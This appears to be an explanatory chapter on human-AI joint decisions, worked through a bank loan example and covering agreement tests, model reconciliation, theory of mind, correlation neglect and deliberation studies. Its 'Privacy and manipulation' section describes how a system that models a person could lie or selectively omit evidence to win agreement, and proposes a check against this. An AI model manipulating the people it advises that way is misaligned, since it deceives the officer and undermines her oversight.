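The live games with people used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. The follow-up to the puzzle study also tested GPT-5.5, but on recorded turns. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, even though they made many more errors when instructions were vague.

In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) tested eight models as matchers, with GPT-5.4 playing the director using descriptions written by people. GPT-5.5 scored about 25 percentage points below human pairs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 7 points below them and equaled them on one set of baskets. The gap may therefore be narrowing, at least for understanding descriptions. The models did worst when they had to get all their information by asking questions, and their stated confidence often exceeded their accuracy.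 These results don't show how well a person and a current model would do together.

### A rule for accepting a name

Mixed pairs have done better in simpler settings. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, studied a naming game in which both partners attend to the same object. One proposes a name, and the other accepts it or keeps the current one. Let *c* be the category in which the listener has placed the object, *s* its current name and *s*\* the proposed name. The rule is to accept with probability

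min(1, *P*(*c* | *s*\*) ÷ *P*(*c* | *s*))

The listener always accepts a name that fits its own category at least as well as the current one. If a name fits half as well as the current one, the listener accepts it half of the time.

This amounts to joint inference because of how the proposals arise. Let *a* be the speaker's category and *b* the listener's. Someone who knew both would give each name a probability proportional to

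*P*(*s*) × *P*(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*b* | *s*)

The speaker proposes names in proportion to *P*(*s*) × *P*(*a* | *s*), so the proposals reflect how common each name is and what the speaker knows. The listener supplies the remaining factor, *P*(*b* | *s*), by accepting or refusing each proposal. Over many turns, each name comes up in proportion to its probability given both sides' information, without either side showing the other its evidence. Statisticians call this procedure the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.

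Suppose the officer's evidence favours calling an applicant's income "stable" by 4 to 1, so she proposes "stable" 80% of the time and "unstable" 20%. The system's evidence favours "unstable" by 2 to 1, so it accepts a change to "stable" half the time and a change to "unstable" every time. If the current name is "unstable", it changes with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the current name is "stable", it changes with probability 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. In the long run the name is therefore "stable" two thirds of the time, or odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying the two sides' odds gives the same answer, since 4 × ½ = 2. If the system accepted every proposal, the name would be "stable" 80% of the time, and the system's own evidence would have no effect.

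In the experiment, 69 people each worked with a computer program, a small statistical model rather than a language model, to name ten images of notched circles. The images belonged to three overlapping groups. People saw the circles' size and notch angle, but only in grey, while the program received only their brightness and colour. Neither could sort the images reliably alone. After 200 turns, the researchers compared each side's sorting with the true groups, using a score where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

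| How the program treated people's proposals | Program, before → after | People, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic rule | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.49 |
| Always accepted | −0.04 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| Always rejected | −0.06 → 0.40 | 0.34 → 0.32 |

The program learned most under the probabilistic rule, though its lead over the version that always accepted was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). People gained little, and their final scores under these two versions were about the same. People's own decisions followed the rule loosely. The researchers estimated that they accepted about 20% of proposals that the rule would almost never accept and about 85% of those it would always accept. The rule also requires the two sides' evidence to be independent once the name is known, like the entries in a weight-of-evidence table, which wasn't quite true here because both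 sides saw brightness.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, had people and Llama 3 70B develop an artificial language together. Each participant first learned 15 nonsense words, such as "watopo", for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. Partners then took turns naming a picture for the other to pick out from four, and could change the words as they went. Fifteen human pairs improved from 52% correct to 80%. Fifteen pairs of a person and Llama reached 66%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The languages of these mixed pairs resembled those of the human pairs more than those of pairs of Llamas, which often used one word for several meanings.

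In both games, the partners had a small, fixed set of cases, and the AI received each case's features as data instead of interpreting a picture. The names also had no earlier meaning that could cause confusion. A loan page with defined fields has the first two advantages, but both sides already attach a meaning to "stable income."

### An agreement test for terms

Before relying on a term, the officer and the system can each apply it separately to new cases and compare the results:

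1. They write the definition on the page and choose about twenty past files that they didn't use to write it, including some borderline ones.
2. The officer labels each file. The system does the same in a new session, with access to the page and the files but not to her labels or their earlier conversation.
3. They calculate how often they agree and correct this for chance.
4. They discuss each disagreement, revise the definition and repeat the test with different files.

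The new session matters because otherwise the system might copy her labels or rely on explanations that won't be available later. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines the related problem of whether an agreement survives when an assistant compresses a conversation into stored memory and uses that memory in a later session.

Suppose the first test of "stable income" gives these results:

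| | System: stable | System: not stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer: stable | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Officer: not stable | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 15 of the 20 files, or 75%, which sounds acceptable. But the officer calls 80% of the files stable and the system 75%, so they would often agree even if their labels had nothing to do with each other. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The corrected rate, known as Cohen's kappa, is

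(raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.29

They have therefore achieved only 29% of the possible improvement over chance.

The five disagreements are more useful than the score. The three businesses that only the officer rated stable each depend on one customer who pays every month. She looked at the regular payments, while the system marked the businesses down for depending on one customer. The two that only the system rated stable are seasonal shops whose yearly totals hardly change but which earn almost nothing in winter. The two sides redefine "stable income" to mean that no month in the past year fell below half the monthly average, and they list dependence on one customer separately.

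In a second test with 20 new files, both sides label 12 "stable" and 6 "not stable", and each labels one file "stable" that the other does not. Raw agreement is now 90%, chance agreement is 54.5%, and the corrected rate is 0.78. Twenty files give only a rough estimate, and the standard error for the first corrected rate was nearly 0.3. The bank should use more files if much depends on the term. It should also run the system twice on the same files, because a system that labels the same file differently on each run can't agree reliably with anyone else.

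When both sides apply the definition in the same way, they know what they can write on the page, though the definition may still be useless. Under the new definition, the applicant's contract can't yet count as stable income, because it hasn't produced a year of payments. The officer has to enter it as expected income, and she and the system can then argue about how likely the customer is to pay.

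## Modelling the person: beliefs, priorities and limits of reasoning

The officer and the system now mean the same thing by "expected income", but the system has no information about why she expects the new customer to pay. If she has seen the customer's accounts, the system should ask what was in them. If she is assuming that the system has already checked them, it should tell her that it hasn't. If she thinks payment is no more likely than the system does, but is more concerned about turning away a sound business, they disagree about priorities, not facts.

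To tell these cases apart, the system needs a cognitive model of the officer, an explicit account of how she forms beliefs and makes choices. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that an AI agent must at least approximate how the person sees the task, what the person wants, and how the person sees the agent. For joint decisions, the agent should also represent common errors of reasoning, because someone with correct beliefs can still combine them wrongly.

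| What the system has to represent | In the loan case | Method |
|---|---|---|
| What the person believes about the task | The officer hasn't opened the credit file | Model reconciliation |
| What the person wants | How much she minds losing a sound customer | Inference from her actions |
| What the person believes about the AI | She assumes it judges new contracts as well as it reads payment records | Item response models |
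| How the person departs from ideal reasoning | She counts the same accounts twice | Models of particular errors; general predictors of choice |

### Correcting the belief that matters

Model reconciliation explains a decision by finding where the person's picture differs from the AI's. Let *M* be the model the AI plans with, and let *M*′ be the person's version of it. Each model assigns a cost to every possible plan. An explanation is a set of changes, *E*, to the person's model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call it complete if the AI's plan, π\*, is then optimal in the person's model too:

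cost of π\* ≤ cost of π, for every plan π, calculated in *M*′ with the changes *E*

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest *E* that achieves this.

Suppose the officer knows about the reserves but hasn't heard of the contract or opened the credit file. She puts the odds of repayment at 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, above the 3 to 1 that the bank requires, and she expects the system to approve the loan. The file holds three more facts: the late payments (a factor of 0.25), an earlier loan that the business repaid ahead of time (1.4) and a change of address (1). With all three, the odds are 2.8 to 1, or a 74% chance of repayment, so the system declines the loan.

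Telling her only about the late payments lowers her odds to 2 to 1, enough to make declining the right decision in her model too. Neither of the other facts would do that, so the minimally complete explanation is "late payments". This explanation is true and short, but it leaves her thinking that the applicant is at 67% when the system's own figure is just below the threshold. She has no way of knowing that any further evidence that multiplied the odds by 1.1 would change the system's decision to an approval. A minimal explanation suits someone who only has to accept a plan, but someone who may want to argue with it also needs the facts that point the other way.

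Chakraborti and colleagues ran two small studies with a simulated rescue robot. In one, 22 students explained the robot's routes to a teammate whose map was out of date. Most listed every difference between the maps, but when asked to use as little information as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations. Many added notes of their own. More students thought the map differences were necessary for an explanation than thought they were sufficient.

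In the other study, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were optimal and could give up a few points for an explanation. Those who did so mostly judged correctly. The robot could avoid explaining itself by taking the route the person expected, but those routes were less efficient, averaging 16 units compared with 5.5 for its best ones, and people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The study had no control group. The robot's map was always the right one, so the results show that people can absorb a correction from the AI, but the study did not test whether they can notice when the AI is wrong.

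The original method also requires the AI to know the person's model already. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When the user asks a question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", a language model checks the robot's list of known objects, its record of what is in the room and the conditions for each action until it finds something that conflicts with the question, so it infers only the difference that matters at that moment. The user can also object ("But the microwave is open!"), and the robot then corrects its record.

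In 40 test situations, each run three times, the system correctly explained every missing object and 79% of the unmet conditions. Some errors came from the robot's labels. It had stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an Ikea bag. Adding a glossary raised the 79% to 92%. Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

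A bank could use the same procedure. The officer asks why the system won't approve the loan, the system looks for the entries that prevent approval, and she replies that the bank caused some of the late payments. Unlike the robot, the system should keep its own record and enter her objection separately, as in the argument graph.

### Inferring beliefs and goals from actions

People often reveal what they think through what they do. Bayesian theory of mind treats an action as evidence about the beliefs and goals behind it. It assumes that people mostly choose actions that serve their goals, given what they believe, and reasons backwards. The probability of a combination of belief and goal, after seeing an action, is proportional to

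*P*(action | belief, goal) × *P*(belief, goal)

Suppose the officer leans towards approval, either because she is relying on the contract or because she is less worried about losses and would lend without it. The system initially assigns each explanation a probability of 50%. The officer then phones the new customer to confirm the contract. If the system assigns this call a probability of 60% when she is relying on the contract and 20% when she isn't, the probability that she is relying on it rises to 75%.

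Nobody answers the phone, and she approves the loan anyway. The system assigns this a probability of 10% if she is relying on the contract and 80% if she isn't. The odds that she is relying on it therefore fall from 3 to 3 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%. The system should now ask her about her priorities instead of looking for more evidence about the contract.

These percentages often come from a rule that makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(*k* × *value*), where *value* is how well the action serves someone with that belief and goal. If *k* is 0, the person acts at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best action. A system that sets *k* too high will treat her mistakes as evidence of what she wants.

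A single choice usually fits several explanations. A loan officer who approves a loan may think the chance of repayment is 89% and require 75%, or think it is 67% and require 60%. If the officer phones someone to check a fact before deciding, the call suggests that the fact mattered to the decision, because people seldom check facts that couldn't change their minds. Asking the officer is often quicker than inferring the reasons from what the officer does.

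Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, make this kind of inference central to "thought partners", AI systems that understand the person, that the person can understand, and that share an accurate picture of the world with the person. They propose that engineers build explicit models of the person and the task, with language models as one component, instead of hoping that such understanding will emerge from training on more text.

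The models would also include limits on time, memory and attention. Resource rationality, one approach to this, assumes that people use these resources sensibly. If the officer reads only the first page of a long file, the system shouldn't infer that she considers the rest irrelevant, because she may have had only ten minutes to read it.

The officer can inspect and correct an explicit model, but the model can only choose among the explanations someone has given it. If she favours the loan because she knows the owner's previous business did well, and that reason isn't among them, the system may become very confident in a wrong explanation. Collins and colleagues offer a research direction, not a tested system, and acknowledge that some cognitive scientists dispute the theories behind it.

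### When both sides have read the same accounts

The officer can also count the same evidence twice when she combines the system's advice with her own judgement. She reads the applicant's accounts, gives the reserves a factor of 2 and arrives at odds of 8 to 1 (89%). The system has read the same accounts and reports that they double the odds. If she treats this as fresh evidence, she doubles the odds again and gets 16 to 1 (94%). The odds should have stayed at 8 to 1, because both judgements rest on the same accounts. Psychologists call this correlation neglect.

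Both figures are above the bank's threshold, so counting the accounts twice does not change the decision. But the late payments multiply the odds by 0.25. The correct odds are then 2 to 1, and the bank should decline. If it counts the accounts twice, it gets 4 to 1 and approves.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much independent evidence can add. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags raise it to 83% if they are based on separate evidence. If the doctor and the system have read the same scan in the same way, the second flag adds nothing, and a doctor who overlooks this will be far too confident.

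A later paper by the same team, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), turns the idea into a model that researchers can fit to data. Let *h* be the logarithm of the factor from the person's evidence, *a* the same for the AI's, and λ the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person decides by the sum

*w*₁ × *h* + *w*₂ × *a*

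If the two are equally capable, the ideal value of both weights is 1 ÷ (1 + λ). With no overlap, each weight is 1 and the evidence adds up. With complete overlap, each is ½, so two reports of the same doubling count as one. If half of the system's evidence were new to the officer, each weight would be ⅔. Two factors of 2 would then combine into a factor of about 2.5, and the odds would be about 10 to 1 (91%). A person who neglects the overlap instead uses *h* + β × *a*, where β is her trust in the AI.

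AI advice never makes an ideal reasoner less accurate. It can make someone less accurate if she trusts the AI fully (β = 1), ignores the overlap between its evidence and hers, and already has more than half of its evidence. At 90% overlap, advice lowers her accuracy when the AI's capability, meaning how informative its evidence is, is below 80% of hers. Between 80% and 107%, the two together do better than either alone. Above 107%, the AI alone does better than the two together. Lower trust limits the damage from a weak AI, but it also wastes more of a strong AI's evidence.

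The formulas imply that the damage is small in this setting. For a person who is right 76% of the time on her own, accuracy drops by just over one percentage point at worst. But the model assumes that she chooses whichever answer is more likely, so exaggerating all the evidence equally doesn't change her choice. It can change the decision of a bank that requires odds of 3 to 1, as the late-payments example shows.

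Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers gave their own answer, saw one from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. The analysis used 2,199 such pairs of answers from 315 workers. Advice raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight.

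They didn't ignore the overlap completely, since a version of the model that assumed they did fitted much worse. The data can't show how aware of the overlap they were, because there was little of it to notice. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and ranged from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning.

The researchers then simulated workers who were better at judging when to trust the AI. Where a worker and the AI had disagreed, the simulation replaced the worker's final answer with whichever of the two answers was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question.

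| AI system | AI alone | Workers with AI | After the simulated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 78.1% |

The correction gained 2.6 points with GPT-4o, mostly by following the model more often, but lost 1.4 points with Llama. Kong and colleagues think the workers did better than the correction there because they could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning.

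Even the gain with GPT-4o would probably be smaller in practice. The researchers measured the AI's accuracy on each question by running it up to 50 times and checking the results against the correct answer, which nobody knows for a new loan. The workers didn't have that information either, so some of their apparent distrust may have been uncertainty about which answers were reliable.

The loan officer and the system read mostly the same file, so their overlap is probably much higher than 13%. To remedy this, the shared page should show the accounts once, with both sides' readings next to each other, and never list the system's recommendation as evidence. Both papers also suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack. For the bank, this means a system that looks for things the officer hasn't seen instead of confirming what she has already seen.

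### What people expect of the AI

How much weight the officer gives the system depends on what she thinks it can do. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured such expectations with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It explains a test score by the difference between a person's ability, *a*, and the difficulty of the questions, *d*:

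score = *f*(*a* − *d*)

where *f* converts the difference into a number of correct answers, with some random variation. Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to the scores people expected an AI to get, so that *a* became the ability they attributed to it.

In one study, 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. The AI and the other person were about equally accurate. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set, but expected another person to beat them by only 0.8. Others saw the true scores after every set, but after 16 sets they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

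Participants also expected the AI to be about equally good at everything. Its ability actually varied across art history, video games, cities and mathematics about as much as another person's did, but participants thought its abilities were much more closely linked. When a weak AI did worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including two where they had already been too pessimistic.

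The AI systems in that experiment are long out of date, and expectations have presumably changed too, but later studies still find large errors. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted what character traits these would produce. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, generally overestimating the good ones and underestimating the bad. Reading a system's written reasoning may not help much, since the 80 participants in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) correctly identified which steps depended on which only 29% of the time.

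These expectations also affect how people use evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice (a correlation of 0.43) and less likely to use the underlying evidence (−0.29). One participant said they had to check the AI's claims because they distrusted it.

A bank can adapt the method of Kelly and colleagues without fitting any equations. It can show the officer a dozen past applications from each kind of applicant, such as shops, builders and new businesses, and ask her to guess how many the system judged correctly. Comparing her guesses with the record shows where she overestimates the system. The system can then warn her in those cases instead of attaching the same caution to every application.

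### Bargaining with someone who is modelling you

In a negotiation, the officer is also trying to work out what the system wants. Researchers call reasoning about another mind's reasoning recursive theory of mind, and distinguish it by order:

- At order zero, the system predicts behaviour from past behaviour. It notes that the officer has rejected three proposals to decline.
- At order one, it infers a goal behind her behaviour, such as keeping sound businesses as customers.
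- At order two, it considers what she infers from its own proposals. It might offer to lend half now to show her that it objects to the missing contract, not to the business.

Much of the evidence comes from Colored Trails, a board game designed for studying negotiation. In one version, two players start in the middle of a board with 25 coloured tiles. Each player has four coloured chips and a secret goal tile, and must give up a chip of the matching colour to move onto a tile. The players take turns proposing trades. If one asks for a black chip, a first-order opponent works out how much that chip would help with each possible goal, rules out the goals for which it would be useless, and favours those for which it was the best request.

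De Weerd and colleagues programmed agents of different orders to play this game against each other. Second-order reasoning helped much more than first-order reasoning, because it let agents consider what their offers communicated. When people played against the agents, they used second-order reasoning much more often if they were unknowingly facing a second-order agent, according to *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017). *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills* reports that people often fail to use theory of mind when it would help them, but that practice against such agents can improve this. A system that uses second-order reasoning to bargain may therefore make the officer think harder too.

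Reasoning beyond order two seems to add little. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* simulates a buyer that hides its preferences from a seller. A seller that reasons one step further becomes sceptical of nearly everything the buyer does, which leaves an even more sophisticated buyer with few ways to gain. The computation required also grows exponentially with the order. An agent that considers 10 possible models of its partner must solve 10 planning problems at order one, 100 at order two and 1,000 at order three.

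A realistic model of people may matter more than a deep one. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists several programs that played versions of Colored Trails against people. One followed a game-theoretic equilibrium, which assumes that opponents calculate perfectly, and it didn't significantly outperform people in any role. Two others learned from data on human behaviour and significantly outperformed people in every role.

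### General predictors of human choice

Those programs learned how people play one game. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to predict human choices in psychology experiments of all kinds. They built it by training a version of Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In almost all of these experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised cognitive models.

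Critics accept the predictions but doubt that Centaur reasons as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced a task's description with an instruction to choose option A, and Centaur still tended to give answers that fitted the original task. This suggests that it had partly learned patterns in the data instead of working out what each task required.

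Even a correct prediction is of limited use in a joint decision. If Centaur predicted an 80% probability that the officer would approve the loan, the system still couldn't determine from this whether she trusts the contract, cares less about losses or has counted the accounts twice, and each of these calls for a different response. A general predictor like Centaur could be more useful for checking a simple model of the officer. If the simple model predicts her choices much worse than Centaur does, it is probably missing something.

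### How much to model

The system can stop refining its model of the officer when more detail wouldn't change what it does next. For example, the staged loan ranks first for any weight on avoiding losses between about 0.36 and 0.67, so the system can propose it without finding out whether the officer's weight is 0.45 or 0.55. If its estimate is around 0.36, a question is worth her time because a small error could change which option ranks first.

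An elaborate model of a person can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) asked language models to predict what users expected from a response. Users expressed about three expectations each, and the strongest model predicted only around 40% of them, even when it could make many more than three guesses. It was better at predicting expectations about presentation than practical or legal requirements, which a bank would care about most.

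Capable models also have trouble simulating less capable reasoners. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) prompted language models to answer exam questions as weaker students would, but they still got the answers right. A system that has to guess what a tired officer might overlook could fail in the same way.

Wrong assumptions about the officer's errors can do as much harm as the errors themselves. Suppose she confirms the reserves from a source the system has never seen. If that evidence is independent and equally strong, 16 to 1 is correct. A system that assumes she is double counting and changes the odds back to 8 to 1 without telling her discards good evidence. It should ask her where the second figure came from.

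The officer should therefore be able to read and change the system's beliefs about her, just like its beliefs about the applicant. An entry might read "assumes you haven't seen the credit file" or "assumes you would accept a 70% chance of repayment", and she can correct either in seconds.

### Privacy and manipulation

That record shouldn't be part of the loan file, where managers and applicants could read it. A detailed model of the officer might show when she gets tired, which arguments sway her and how often she gives way, and her employer could use this to assess her. According to a survey in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), language models can estimate a writer's age, gender, education and social status without being asked to, even from anonymised text. In one study, researchers read such estimates from a model's internal activity with an average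 accuracy of 80% on real conversations, and the estimates improved as a conversation went on. The bank should keep only what the decision needs and delete it afterwards, though deleting a written profile doesn't stop a system from making the same inferences again.

A model of a person that helps the system explain itself also helps it manipulate that person. The equation for model reconciliation does not require the changes to be true, so a program that searches for the smallest change that would make the officer accept its plan may find a lie rather than a missing fact. Sreedharan and colleagues treat deception alongside explanation for this reason, and describe the micro-targeting of social media users as a weaponised form of the same modelling.

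The system can mislead the officer without lying. If it models her as tending to count evidence twice, it can present the same accounts in three accurate charts. If it models her as rarely asking follow-up questions, it can mention the late payments and leave out the loan that the business repaid early. A system could learn to do this without anyone intending it if its training rewarded getting people to agree.

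A reasonable rule is that the system may use its model of the officer to decide how to present the evidence, but not which evidence to include or how much weight to give it. It can highlight the one fact she is missing as long as the others remain visible. The bank can test this by running the same application twice, once with the profile of a cautious officer and once with that of a generous one. The wording and highlighting may differ, but the entries, factors and recommendation should be identical.

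## Negotiating from a disagreement to a decision

The officer and the system may still disagree after correcting each other's beliefs. Suppose she puts the chance of repayment at 89% and the system puts it at 67%. They could exchange only their estimates, discuss the loan one entry at a time, or trade concessions on its terms. Each of these procedures needs more structure than the one before. For disagreements about facts, exchanging estimates is suitable when the reasons are hard to put into words, and discussing entries is suitable when someone can state them. Discussing entries also often reveals that the two sides were using a word differently. Trading concessions is suitable for disagreements about priorities.

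### Exchanging estimates

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners can't knowingly go on disagreeing about a probability. The proof assumes that both start from the same prior probabilities and update them correctly on whatever evidence they have. If their current estimates are also common ground, which economists call common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if neither reasoner has shown the other any evidence.

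This works because an estimate is evidence. When the officer hears 67%, she learns that the system has found unfavourable evidence, so she should lower her own figure. If she lowers it only to 85%, the system can infer that her evidence is strong. They can keep exchanging estimates until neither one's estimate gives the other new information.

People and AI systems start from different assumptions and make mistakes when they update their beliefs. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the assumption of perfect reasoning with a requirement about track records. A person and a model predict the outcomes of a long series of cases, one a day. For each case, the model announces an estimate, the person replies with their own, and they take turns revising until two successive estimates are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome.

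Conversation calibration groups days by the round, the model's estimate in that round, and the person's estimate just before it. Within each group, the average outcome must equal the model's estimate. The person's estimates must meet the same condition in the rounds where she speaks.

Suppose the system opens with 67% and the officer replies with 89%. If 82% of businesses repaid in past cases that began this way, the system should now report 82%. With ε = 0.1, they have agreed, because 82% is within ten points of 89%.

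If both sides are calibrated in this sense, they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of days. For ε = δ = 0.1, they come within ten points of each other after at most 1,000 rounds on at least 90% of days.

The bound comes from the limited amount of error that replies can remove. An estimate's squared error is the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). On days when the officer says *q* and the system replies *p*, the average outcome is *p*, so replacing *q* with *p* lowers the average squared error by exactly (*p* − *q*)². If they still disagree, the two estimates differ by at least ε, so the reduction is at least ε². If more than a share δ of the days continued for *K* rounds without agreement, those rounds would lower the average error over all days by at least *K* × δ × ε². The error can't start above 1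 or fall below 0, so *K* can't exceed 1/(ε²δ). Since no reply raises the average error, the final estimates are also at least as accurate on average as either side's first ones.

The limit of 1,000 estimates, which would be impractical for a loan decision, is a worst-case bound. It covers every possible series of cases, however much evidence each side has, and many pairs might agree after two or three rounds. The bound can also be loose. For example, the average squared error of a calibrated estimate never exceeds 0.25, which alone cuts the limit to about 250. However, the bound doesn't give the typical length of an exchange, and it sets no limit for the remaining 10% of days.

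The calibration requirement is a bigger problem for the bank than the number of rounds. Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that, given enough cases, makes any predictive model approximately meet the requirement with any partner, but no algorithm can do this for the officer. To check whether she meets the requirement, the bank would need many loans for every pair of estimates, and each loan takes years to succeed or fail. The bank also never finds out whether the businesses it turned away would have repaid.

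The two sides can also stop within ten points of each other but on opposite sides of the bank's 75% threshold. At 70% and 79%, for example, one still favours declining and the other approving. In another version of the protocol, each side names only the action it prefers, so the officer does not have to give numbers. The two sides agree when each rates the other's action as at most ε worse than its own. With a matching calibration condition, the bound falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds.

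Suppose again that the bank earns 10,000 on a repaid loan and loses 30,000 on a default. The possible results span 40,000, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to 4,000. Lending loses 2,000 on average if the chance of repayment is 70% and earns 1,600 if it is 79%. Both amounts are below 4,000, so neither side strongly objects to the other's choice. The two sides therefore count as agreeing, and the bank needs a rule for choosing between lending and refusing.

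### When agreement leaves evidence unused

Two sides can also agree too soon. Suppose the contract is with either a hotel or a retailer, one of which is insolvent. The officer knows that the hotel signed but not which company is insolvent. The system knows that the hotel is insolvent but not which company signed. Each puts the chance that the customer can pay at 50%, so they agree immediately and stop. If the officer had named the customer, both would have known that the contract was worthless.

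Collina and colleagues cite two 2023 papers on when agreement does pool everything both sides know. Kong and Schoenebeck showed that it does if the two sides' evidence is independent given the outcome, which is also the condition for multiplying factors in a weight-of-evidence table. Frongillo and colleagues proved a related result for substitutes, where each side's evidence adds less once the other's is known. The two facts about the hotel are the opposite, because each is useless without the other.

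Exchanging estimates therefore suits decisions that a bank makes often and can check quickly, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent, especially if experienced staff have hunches they can't explain. It is a poor fit for a single business loan, because the record would contain only a series of percentages and nobody reading it later could tell that the contract was the reason for approval.

### Discussing the decision item by item

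Usually the officer can explain at least part of her estimate. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system that locates the items on which a person and an AI disagree and has them discuss those. Their example is graduate admissions. Each side states how many percentage points every attribute of an applicant, such as grades or recommendation letters, adds to or takes away from the chance of admission. A discussion runs as follows:

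1. The person sets a slider for each attribute, and the software adds these up into an overall estimate. The person sees the AI's figures only after submitting their own.
2. The interface shows both sets of figures side by side, and the AI points out attributes on which they differ substantially. The researchers used a gap of 15 points.
3. The person types an argument, question or objection. A language model works out which attribute it concerns and what kind of argument it is, and a program retrieves matching statistics. If the person argues that a grade average is only slightly low, for example, the program finds where it ranks among all applicants.
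4. The language model writes a reply, under instructions to stay consistent with those statistics and with the AI's figures.
5. The language model scores the person's argument, and a formula revises the AI's figure. The person can revise their own figure, continue the discussion or move to another attribute.

The language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, handles only the conversation. The predictions come from a small statistical model that the researchers trained on invented applicant profiles. The AI's figures are each attribute's share of a prediction, calculated with a standard method called SHAP.

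Let *A* be the AI's current figure for an attribute and *H* the person's. Let *U* be the AI's uncertainty and *S* the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. The formula is

new AI figure = [(1 − *U*) × *A* + *S* × *H*] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

Suppose the AI counts an applicant's grades as +13 and the person counts them as −5. If the uncertainty is 0.4 and the argument strength is 0.6, both figures have a weight of 0.6, so the AI moves to the midpoint, +4. An argument with a strength of 0.2 would move it only to +8.5.

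### What the admissions experiment found

Ma and colleagues tested the system on 153 people who had been admitted to a US graduate programme but didn't work in admissions. Each judged four applicants. Forty-eight used the deliberation system. Another 51 made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and how much each attribute contributed to it, and then made a final decision. The remaining 54 worked alone.

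| | Deliberation | Explained recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Errors when the AI was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Errors when the AI was right | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Deliberation led to significantly more correct decisions than the explained recommendation did, mainly because people followed fewer of the AI's mistakes. People who worked alone scored in between and took 23 seconds per decision. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from the deliberation group's, so the experiment doesn't show that four minutes of discussion with the AI was better than having no AI.

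The researchers also chose applicants on whom the AI was right only about half the time, although it was right on 80% of the full test set. They expected deliberation to help most when both sides find a case hard. With a more accurate AI, deliberation would prevent fewer errors and might add more. If people's error rates stayed as they are in the table and the AI were right 80% of the time, deliberation would beat the explained recommendation by only about one percentage point. If the AI were right more than roughly 86% of the time, the explained recommendation would do better. Error rates probably wouldn't stay the same on easier cases, but a bank should find out how often its system is right before it asks officers to spend seven times as long on each decision.

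Splitting the decision into items also let people object to specific parts of it. They could not be as precise if they saw only "reject." The AI's model added 11 points for applicants from the US and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia, and 15 of the 48 people in the deliberation group noticed the bias. One asked why the applicant's country mattered at all.

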